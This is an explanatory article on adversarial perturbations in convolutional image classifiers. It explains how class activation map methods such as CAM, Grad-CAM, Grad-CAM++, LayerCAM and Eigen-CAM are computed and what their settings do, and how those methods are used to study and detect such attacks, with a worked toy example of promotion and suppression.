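# Reading adversarial perturbations in convolutional networks with class activation maps and feature maps

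## Convolutional networks, feature maps and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier misidentify the object in it. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers study its effect inside the classifier with feature maps and class activation maps. A feature map shows where in an image a learned pattern occurs. A class activation map adds feature maps together to show where the evidence for one class lies. Both kinds of map can also be used as input to a detector, which flags attacked images.

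Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Transformers, a newer design, have since replaced them in some uses. Researchers first described adversarial perturbations in 2013. Most of the experiments that established the use of maps to study these perturbations came between 2016 and 2023 and used VGG, Inception and ResNet networks, mostly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

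### From pixels to a label

Take a colour photograph of a Japanese spaniel, 224 pixels wide and 224 high. The network receives it as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this grid. A filter is a block of weights, say 3 by 3 positions across all three colours, which makes 27 weights. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and in most networks replaces a negative result with zero. For filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$:

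$$A^k_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b^k + \sum_{c,u,v} w^k_{c,u,v}\, x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ indexes its channels, and $u$ and $v$ index the positions in the filter. The resulting grid $A^k$ is a feature map, which contains the activations that one channel of the layer produces for this image. A unit is the channel itself, seen as a detector of some pattern, and it stays the same from image to image while its feature map changes.

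The next layer takes the whole stack of feature maps and runs its own filters over them. Between convolutional layers, pooling layers shrink the grids by keeping one number, the largest or the average, from each small block. A value in a late feature map therefore depends on a much larger patch of the photograph than a value in an early one. In ResNet-152, the last convolutional stage turns the photograph of the spaniel into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. These cells still roughly match positions in the photograph. The top left cell, for example, depends mostly on the top left of the picture, so it makes sense to lay such a map over the photograph.

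The last layer condenses these maps into one score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, if a network with three classes produces logits of 9 for the spaniel, 7 for another dog and 2 for a bullfrog, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. An attacker who wants "bullfrog" can therefore raise the bullfrog's logit, lower the spaniel's, or do both. The probabilities alone are not enough to tell which of these happened, so studies of attacks often measure logits instead.

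### What early and late layers respond to

Training sets the weights of each filter, so nobody chooses the pattern it responds to. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, a method for finding out what each unit in a trained network responds to. It uses Broden, a dataset of images in which annotators marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes pixel by pixel. The method enlarges a unit's feature map to the size of the image and keeps the region where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5 per cent over the dataset. It then scores the unit against each marked concept by dividing the area where the region and the concept overlap by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

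In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) applied network dissection to four layers of ResNet-152, using what they describe as a looser cut-off of 5 per cent. Colour and texture detectors dominated the shallow layers, and detectors of parts and whole objects became more common in the deep ones. They counted only the 100 units in each layer that an attack disturbed most, so the result does not cover the whole network, but it is consistent with receptive patches growing with depth. Object-level representation refers to the late-layer units, and the image regions, that respond to a whole object or to its parts.

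Labels of this kind are rough. A score of 0.04 means that the concept and the unit's active region share only 4 per cent of their combined area, so a "lamp" unit may be active on much that is not a lamp. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had earlier questioned reading units one at a time in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared the images that most activated single late units with those that most activated random mixtures of units, and judged the two sets equally coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. If so, an attack could alter what a layer represents without any one unit standing out.

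### The perturbation as an optimisation problem

The same 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name and stated the search for one as a constrained minimisation. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $C$ that returns the label with the highest logit, and a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

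The vector $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation, and $x' = x + \delta$ is the adversarial example. The last condition ensures that $x'$ is a valid image. The definition has changed little since. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) also adds a crafted $\delta$ to an image so that the predicted label differs from that of the original.

Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, label a row of unrelated photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples. Random noise is far less harmful because the damage depends on the direction of the change. In their test on a small, non-convolutional network for handwritten digits, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 caused an error on every image, while random noise of strength 0.1 caused none and noise of strength 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent.

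Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the problem round. They fix a set $S$ of allowed perturbations and look for the one that does most harm:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the output of a network with weights $\theta$ fits the true label $y$. A search for the smallest adversarial perturbation tends to stop just across the boundary of the wrong class, whereas a search within a fixed budget can use the full budget and end up well past that boundary.

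Either way, the attacker needs a way to measure the size of the perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures in common use. $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. If an attack shifts all 150,528 values of the spaniel photograph by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the $L_\infty$ size is about 0.004 and the $L_2$ size is about 1.5. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same $L_2$ size, about 1.7, but an $L_\infty$ size of 1. A perturbation's appearance therefore depends largely on which measure the attacker uses. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

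### The patterns that different attacks leave

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM changes every input value by the same tiny amount, up or down depending on which direction raises the loss. An amount equal to the smallest 8-bit step was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, gave their example image.

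Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the sum of many small changes. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. For the spaniel photograph, with weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 1/255, the score moves by 5.9. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. This calculation is correct for a linear model, but how far it applies to deep networks is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which networks behaved less linearly along the line from an image to its FGSM version than in random directions.

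Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and reached nearly the same loss every time, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Both FGSM and PGD leave faint noise on the background as much as on the dog.

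DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for a small total change instead. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reported perturbations on GoogLeNet with an average length of 0.19 per cent of the image's length, against 4.7 per cent for FGSM set just strong enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of images. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a version for each of the three measures. The $L_2$ version is the usual one, and it changes some regions of the image much more than others.

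Xu and colleagues divided 5,000 adversarial examples into cells of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one cell at a time and recorded how the logits changed. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the strength of the perturbation in a cell predicted its effect fairly well. The link was weaker for the iterative form of FGSM, a close relative of PGD, because that attack changes every pixel whether or not it matters much. A picture of the noise therefore cannot show which part of the image caused the effect, and one has to look at the network's response to it.

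Local attacks limit the area of the change rather than its strength. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel, with no limit on how much it could change. They fooled AlexNet on 16 per cent of ImageNet test images, with an average confidence of only 23 per cent in the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, their success rates on three networks ranged from 23 to 35 per cent, and were roughly two to three times higher on a version of the test set that already contained blur, rotation and bad pixels. An adversarial patch is larger and easily visible. The patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) does not depend on the image, so an attacker can print it and place it anywhere in a scene. Calling it a perturbation stretches the definition, because it is small only in area.

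A network that resists one pattern of perturbation may not resist another. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a network that is vulnerable to the usual spread-out attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. Detectors may not generalise any better.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. For both, "target label" here means the wrong class that the attack leads to, and "true label" means the correct one. According to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), an untargeted attack optimises for lower confidence in the true label, and a targeted attack for higher confidence in the chosen one. This makes untargeted attacks easier. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) add in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*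 that targeted attacks tend to need larger perturbations and succeed less often. In practice the two objectives overlap, because any successful attack has to put the target label's logit above the true label's. Xu and colleagues found targeted attacks that did this by both raising the target label's logit and lowering the true label's, which they call promotion and suppression.

Attacks also differ in the access they require. White-box attacks, such as FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, use gradients, which the attacker computes from the network's architecture and weights. Black-box attacks don't require this knowledge. Score-based attacks, such as the one-pixel attack, use the probabilities that the classifier returns, and decision-based attacks use only the label. Transfer attacks create an adversarial example on a surrogate network that the attacker controls and rely on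 it also fooling the target network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews these attacks. Writers use "grey-box" inconsistently for the cases in between. Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the training data but not the architecture, while *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses it for one who knows part of the network's structure.

An attacker may have full access to a classifier but not know that a detector protects it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test of the defence.

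### Explaining, locating and detecting an attack

People use activation maps for three purposes, and the inputs are not the same for all three. To explain an attack, an analyst compares the maps of a clean image and its attacked version. Xu and colleagues draw four class activation maps for each pair, one for the true label and one for the target label on each image. The two images differ only by the perturbation, so it causes any difference between their maps for the same label.

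Locating the change inside the network also normally requires both the original and perturbed images. The analyst runs both through the network and compares their feature maps layer by layer to see where a difference that is invisible in the pixels becomes a difference in object-level representation.

A detector has to work without the clean original, because a classifier in use receives only a single image. If the operator had the original, comparing the two images would reveal the attack. The operator also does not know the true label, only the predicted one, which is the true label if the image is clean and the classifier is right, and the target label if someone has attacked the image. A detector therefore cannot measure how a map has changed. It can only test whether the map looks unusual compared with those of clean images in general, and clean images vary a great deal.

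In *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022) built a detector that computes one number from the network's response to a suspect image and compares it with a threshold. They noticed that attacked images tended to produce a broader response than clean ones, but the number's distributions for attacked and clean images overlapped. For one clean photograph of a submarine, the response of their VGG19 network fell on an object in the background. A detector based on the assumption that the response falls on the main object could have mistaken this photograph for an attacked one.

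## Computing a class activation map and choosing its settings

Methods for turning one layer's feature maps into a class activation map differ mainly in how they weight each feature map and whether that weight depends on the class. With any method, the analyst also has to choose a class, a layer, a colour scale and a way to handle negative values. Any of these choices can change the map as much as an attack does.

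### The logit as the mean of a map

The original method applies to networks that end in global average pooling. Such a network replaces each of its last feature maps with the map's average, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that this network already contains a map for every class. Let $Z$ be the number of cells in a feature map and $w^c_k$ the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Then

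$$z^c = \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The derivation only swaps the order of two sums. The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map (CAM), and the logit is its spatial mean. In a 7 by 7 map, a cell with value 10 adds 10/49, or about 0.2, to the logit. Many networks also add a constant to each logit that doesn't come from any cell. Zhou and colleagues set this constant to zero and report that this made little or no difference to classification. They also summed the cells instead of averaging them as the formula above does, which changes only the scale.

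Take a network whose last convolutional layer has two channels on a grid of 2 by 2 cells. For a clean photograph, channel 1 has an activation of 8 in the top left cell, channel 2 has 4 in the bottom right, and all other activations are 0. The weights of the two channels are 1 and −0.5 for "dog", and 0.2 and 1 for "cat". The channel averages are 2 and 1, so the dog logit is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the cat logit is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The maps are

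$$M^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The maps for "dog" and "cat" have means of 1.5 and 1.4, which match the class scores. The top left cell supports both classes, but "dog" more strongly. The bottom right cell supports "cat" and counts against "dog". If these are the only two classes, the network assigns "dog" a probability of about 52 per cent.

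ResNet networks end in global average pooling, so their class activation maps can be computed without changing the network. VGG networks have several fully connected layers instead, which Zhou and colleagues had to replace before retraining the network. This raised the share of ImageNet images that VGG misclassified from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. For AlexNet the share rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and they recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding two convolutional layers. Retraining is a particular problem when studying attacks, because the retrained network is no longer the one that the attacker fooled.

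### Weights from gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided retraining by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient $\partial z^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the logit of class $c$ changes when one activation changes. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all cells of a feature map and uses the average as the channel's weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

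ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, so before the ReLU the Grad-CAM map is the CAM divided by $Z$. In the toy network, the weights for "dog" are 0.25 and −0.125. The map has 2 at top left and −0.5 at bottom right, and the ReLU changes the −0.5 to 0.

Grad-CAM no longer matches CAM when more layers lie between the feature maps and the logits, as in VGG. The gradient then varies from cell to cell and from image to image. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearisation of the layers above the feature maps. It therefore holds only for small changes around the given image, and the mean of the map need not equal the logit.

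Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, lists two further weaknesses of gradient weights. Gradients can shrink towards zero in deep networks, and the channel with the largest weight is not always the one that raises the network's confidence most. Score-CAM computes weights without gradients. It masks the image with each feature map and bases that map's weight on the score the network gives the masked image, which requires one pass through the network for every channel.

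### Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM

Averaging the gradient over the whole grid gives small patterns less weight. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells are active. If the gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, the Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The object that activates only two cells almost disappears from the map, even though each of its cells matters as much as any other active cell.

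Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of positive gradients. To get a closed formula, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the exponential of the logit, $Y^c = e^{z^c}$, as the class score. With $g_{ij}$ for $\partial z^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, the channel weight is

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{z^c} g_{ij}\big), \qquad \alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}^2}{2 g_{ij}^2 + g_{ij}^3 \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

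The map is again the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU. The formula for $\alpha$ assumes that the layers above contain only linear operations and ReLUs.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM by showing VGG-16 only the part of each image that the map highlighted. On ImageNet, the network's confidence fell by an average of 37 per cent with Grad-CAM++ and 47 per cent with Grad-CAM. They also measured the share of images on which confidence rose, which was higher with Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet but higher with Grad-CAM on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. According to Pham, later work by Poppi and colleagues showed that both measures are easy to inflate. On the combined measure that Poppi and colleagues proposed instead, the two methods score almost the same, at 76.3 and 76.4 out of 100.

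*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the elaborate weights in Grad-CAM++ add nothing beyond removing negative gradients. The toy network suggests that the equivalence is approximate. All gradients for "cat" are positive, so removing the negative ones changes nothing, yet the top left cell is 0.4 times as bright as the bottom right in the Grad-CAM map and 0.5 times as bright in the Grad-CAM++ map.

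LayerCAM, a method by Jiang and colleagues, gives each cell its own weight:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial z^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

*MetaCAM* (2023), a paper on combining maps, explains the benefit of LayerCAM's cell-by-cell weights. Suppose a channel has a gradient of 1 at top left, −0.2 at bottom right and 0 in the other two cells. The average is 0.2, so Grad-CAM counts any activation at bottom right in favour of the class, although raising it would lower the logit. LayerCAM gives that cell a weight of zero. Cell-by-cell weights also make shallow layers more usable, which is why *VR-FuseNet* (2025) applies LayerCAM to both shallow and deep layers when mapping photographs of the retina. In the toy network, the gradient is constant across each channel, so LayerCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map.

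### Eigen-CAM

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, use neither a class nor a gradient. Write the activations as a matrix $O$ with one row for each cell and one column for each channel. A singular value decomposition finds the combination of channels along which the activations are largest, and the map is the projection of each cell onto it:

$$O = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad L = O\,v_1$$

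Here $v_1$ is the first column of $V$, which Bany Muhammad and Yeasin call the first principal component. In the toy network, $v_1$ is channel 1, because 8 is larger than 4. The map has 8 at top left and 0 elsewhere for both "dog" and "cat". The main evidence for "cat" appears only in the second component. The sign of $v_1$ is arbitrary, so anyone comparing two Eigen-CAM maps has to check that the software has not flipped one of them.

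| Method | Dog, top left | Dog, bottom right | Cat, top left | Cat, bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 8 | −2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM without ReLU | 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 8.96 | 0 | 2.70 | 5.41 |
| LayerCAM | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin applied DeepFool to two images and found that VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps changed but its Eigen-CAM maps hardly did. They inferred that the perturbation mainly affects the fully connected layers. Two images are weak evidence, and the inference does not follow from a stable map. If channel 2 of the toy network rose from 4 to 7, the label would change to "cat", but the Eigen-CAM map would stay exactly the same.

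### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces a different kind of picture. It follows the gradient all the way back to the pixels, so the result has the resolution of the image and shows fine lines where a class activation map shows a blur. Springenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the activation was positive. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the gradient itself must be positive:

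$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

where $f^l$ is the activation at the ReLU, $R^{l+1}$ the signal that arrives from above and $R^l$ the signal that continues downwards. Because the method discards negative gradients at every layer, the result is no longer the gradient of the logit.

Guided backpropagation maps are sharp but barely depend on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found the maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph nearly identical. They therefore multiplied the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, with an enlarged Grad-CAM map and named the product Guided Grad-CAM. In their test on photographs containing two kinds of object, crowd workers identified the class behind a map in 61 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. Studying promotion and suppression involves two classes on one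 image, so a map that looks the same for both is of little use.

### Choosing the class

Zhou and colleagues drew maps for the five most probable classes of one photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. Software often draws the map of the predicted class by default, which gives the true label's map for a clean image and the target label's map for its attacked version. These two maps would probably differ even if the perturbation had left every feature map almost unchanged, so the analyst has to set the class by hand.

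It also matters whether the gradient comes from the logit or from the probability. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the derivative of the softmax probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_m p_m \frac{\partial z^m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

A map based on the probability of class $c$ mixes the evidence for $c$ with the evidence for all other classes. For "dog" in the toy network, the signed Grad-CAM map is 0.40 at top left and −0.37 at bottom right when computed from the probability, compared with 2 and −0.5 when computed from the logit. The evidence against "dog" looks almost as strong as the evidence for it, because evidence for "cat" lowers the probability of "dog". The derivative of the probability also approaches zero as the probability approaches one, which happens whenever an attack reaches very high confidence.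 Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit. DiffGradCAM, a later variant, uses differences between logits.

### Choosing the layer

Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" at successive layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, and the maps located the cat less well the closer the layer was to the input. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers gave similar maps, with larger changes where the size of the feature maps changed. The last convolutional layer is usually chosen because its maps locate objects best, but it also has the coarsest grid. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers a square 32 pixels wide, and each cell of a 14 by 14 map covers a square 16 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues blame a 14 by 14 grid for a map that missed the thin frames of bicycles.

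Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, which enlarged the map's grid from 7 by 7 cells to 14 by 14. With the finer grid, the top-5 error for locating objects with boxes drawn from the maps fell from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent, although the shortened network classified slightly worse than the original. A shallower layer of an unmodified network also gives a finer grid, but it is not a simple substitute because its units respond more to colour and texture than to objects. A map from that layer may show where an attack disturbed a texture without showing how that changed the logit.

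### Keeping or cutting negative values

Setting negative values to zero makes maps better at locating objects. In a test by Selvaraju and colleagues on ImageNet, Grad-CAM drew a wrong box or chose a wrong class for 59.7 per cent of images with the final ReLU and 75.0 per cent without it. They explain that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture.

An analyst of attacks usually wants to see the negative cells, because an attack can suppress the true label by strengthening the evidence against it. In the toy network, that evidence is the −2 at bottom right. The ReLU sets it to zero, which raises the mean of the dog's CAM to 2, so the mean no longer equals the logit of 1.5. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients before the ReLU and so shows only the regions that count against a class. A signed map drawn in two colours shows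 the evidence both for and against the class.

A program can also discard negative values earlier in the calculation, which changes the result. Suppose channel 2 had an activation of 4 at top left as well. The CAM for "dog" would then be 8 − 2 = 6 in that cell, and a final ReLU would leave it at 6. If the program discards negative gradients first, as Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM do, the cell stays at 8 because the evidence against "dog" is left out. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* reports that some programs do this under the plain name "Grad-CAM". Two laboratories can therefore publish different Grad-CAM maps of the same network and image, so it helps to check the code before comparing them.

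### Normalisation and upsampling

To display a map, software usually stretches its values to run from 0 to 1, either by dividing by the largest value or by subtracting the smallest value first (min-max normalisation). This is harmless for a single map. With two maps, separate stretching can hide a real difference. Suppose a second image produces the same pattern as the toy photograph at half the strength, with activations of 4 and 2. All logits halve, and so does the map for "cat". Divided by their own maxima, both maps become

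$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a viewer sees no difference. Separate stretching can also invent one. If only channel 2 changes, from 4 to 8, the cat map becomes 1.6 at top left and 8 at bottom right. The evidence at top left has not changed. After normalisation, however, that cell has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, and the picture suggests that the evidence there has halved.

Normalisation can also make a class with almost no evidence look well supported. A map with a maximum of 0.001 looks as bright after normalisation as one with a maximum of 10, so the map for "bullfrog" on a clean photograph of a spaniel will still have a bright spot somewhere. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues used the raw scale and treated a class as rejected if its map's maximum stayed below a threshold. Min-max normalisation can also mislead when a map has negative values. It turns the toy network's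 dog map into 1 at top left, 0 at bottom right and 0.2 in the two empty cells, which then appear to hold weak evidence.

Dividing both maps by the same number avoids these errors. With a shared maximum of 8, the two cat maps in the second example both show 0.2 at top left, and the bottom right rises from 0.5 to 1. This works for CAM and for Grad-CAM on the same layer, but less well for Grad-CAM++, because the factor $e^{z^c}$ scales the whole map with the logit. If an attack raises the logit by 5 and leaves the gradients unchanged, the weights become about 148 times larger.

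Choosing a threshold is similarly difficult. To draw a box around an object, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20 per cent of the maximum, Selvaraju and colleagues used 15 per cent, and Bany Muhammad and Yeasin used between 5 and 15 per cent depending on the network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how well the highlighted area matched hand-drawn boxes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.34 and Grad-CAM 0.33 with a threshold of zero, but 0.28 and 0.16 with a threshold of half the maximum. The apparent advantage of Grad-CAM++ thus depended mostly on the threshold.

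The last step enlarges the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring cells. This turns 49 numbers into 50,176 without adding information, so the smooth outlines don't show the outlines of the evidence. Whether this step comes before or after the ReLU matters a little. The exact centre of the enlarged dog map is the average of the four cells, which is 1.5 for the signed map and 2 if the ReLU comes first.

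### Sanity checks

A map can look convincing and have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, block by block from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps after each of the 17 steps. Second, they trained small networks on the digit images of MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion MNIST after shuffling the labels. These networks memorised the training images to more than 95 per cent accuracy but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

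Grad-CAM and the plain gradient changed when the weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. On a network trained with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and found them strikingly similar. They also analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs are active in the small patch around it, and that pattern is different at an edge. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as essentially edge detectors.

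A clean image and its attacked version have nearly the same edges, so their guided backpropagation maps may look alike even when the logits have changed completely. Similar maps therefore don't show that the network processed both images the same way.

Grad-CAM's pass is less convincing by the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of several measures Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. By this index, the Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did, probably because an enlarged coarse map is smooth, and two smooth maps share much of their local structure. SSIM can stay high even when the weights are random, so using it as a map discrepancy calls for caution.

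The tests also support keeping the sign. Integrated gradients is a pixel-level method that multiplies the image by an average of gradients. Its ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar as the weights became random, and the bird in the test photograph remained recognisable. The ranking by signed value lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. Eigen-CAM would fail part of the test because its formula uses nothing from above the chosen layer, so random weights in the classifier could not change its map.

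Later work disputes how much the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated them with eight methods and found, in line with the original result, that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. If a picture shows a single object on a plain background, a map may have few other regions to highlight. The near-identical maps for "cat" and "dog" are still a separate reason not to use guided backpropagation to compare classes.

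### How closely heatmaps track the classifier

Passing a sanity check shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the highlighted region drives the answer. To test whether it does, one can cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this on 2,510 images and compared the ranking of regions by score change with their ranking in the maps. The correlation was weak even for Grad-CAM, at 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.21 for CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation, both older methods.

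Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, using a classifier that separates AI-generated product photographs from real ones. They deleted the region that each map highlighted and checked whether the classifier's score fell further than after deleting a random region. Of seventeen maps, twelve beat random deletion on locally edited photographs and eight did on fully generated ones. Methods that perturb the image did best. No gradient-based CAM showed an advantage over random deletion on either set.

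The classifier was a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, and the traces of image generation were spread over the whole frame. Both could make class activation maps less effective here than at locating a dog in a photograph. But the noise that FGSM and PGD add is similarly spread out, so the result may matter more for attacked images than for ordinary ones. Kuturin and colleagues add that failing to beat the random map does not prove that a map is uninformative.

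They also tested an earlier version of the classifier, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. With that version, no method beat the random map. A map of a classifier's response can't be expected to locate a change that the classifier hardly reacts to. Their controls were a random map, a blob in the centre of the image and an edge map. These are easy to copy, and none of them uses the classifier.

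## Comparing the maps of a clean and an attacked image

Xu and colleagues compare four class activation maps to see how a perturbation changed the evidence in an image. The maps cover the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$, each under both the true label $t_0$ and the target label $t$. Here $F(x,c)$ is the map of image $x$ for class $c$. The difference between $F(x,t_0)$ and $F(x',t_0)$ shows how the evidence for the true label changed, and the difference between $F(x,t)$ and $F(x',t)$ shows the same for the target label.

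In one example from Xu and colleagues, a Carlini-Wagner attack makes the network label an image of a badger "computer". They map the support for each of the two labels in both the clean and the attacked image, then divide all four maps by the largest value in any of them. The region that best supported "badger" in the clean image supports it less in the attacked one, and the region that best supported "computer" now supports it more.

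### Suppression and promotion in the toy network

Suppose an attack on the toy network lowers channel 1's top-left activation from 8 to 6 and raises channel 2's bottom-right activation from 4 to 6. Both channel averages become 1.5. The dog logit is then 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and the cat logit is 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8. The probability of "dog" falls from about 52 to 26 per cent, and the label changes to "cat".

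| Map | Top left | Bottom right | Mean (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, clean image | 8 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Dog, attacked image | 6 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Cat, clean image | 1.6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Cat, attacked image | 1.2 | 6 | 1.8 |

The dog map loses 2 at top left and 1 at bottom right (suppression), while the cat map gains 2 at bottom right (promotion). Each map has four cells, so a change in one cell changes the logit by a quarter as much. The dog logit therefore falls by 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The cat logit gains 0.5 at bottom right and loses 0.1 at top left, because channel 1 also supports "cat" a little. The change in channel 2 both promotes "cat" and suppresses "dog".

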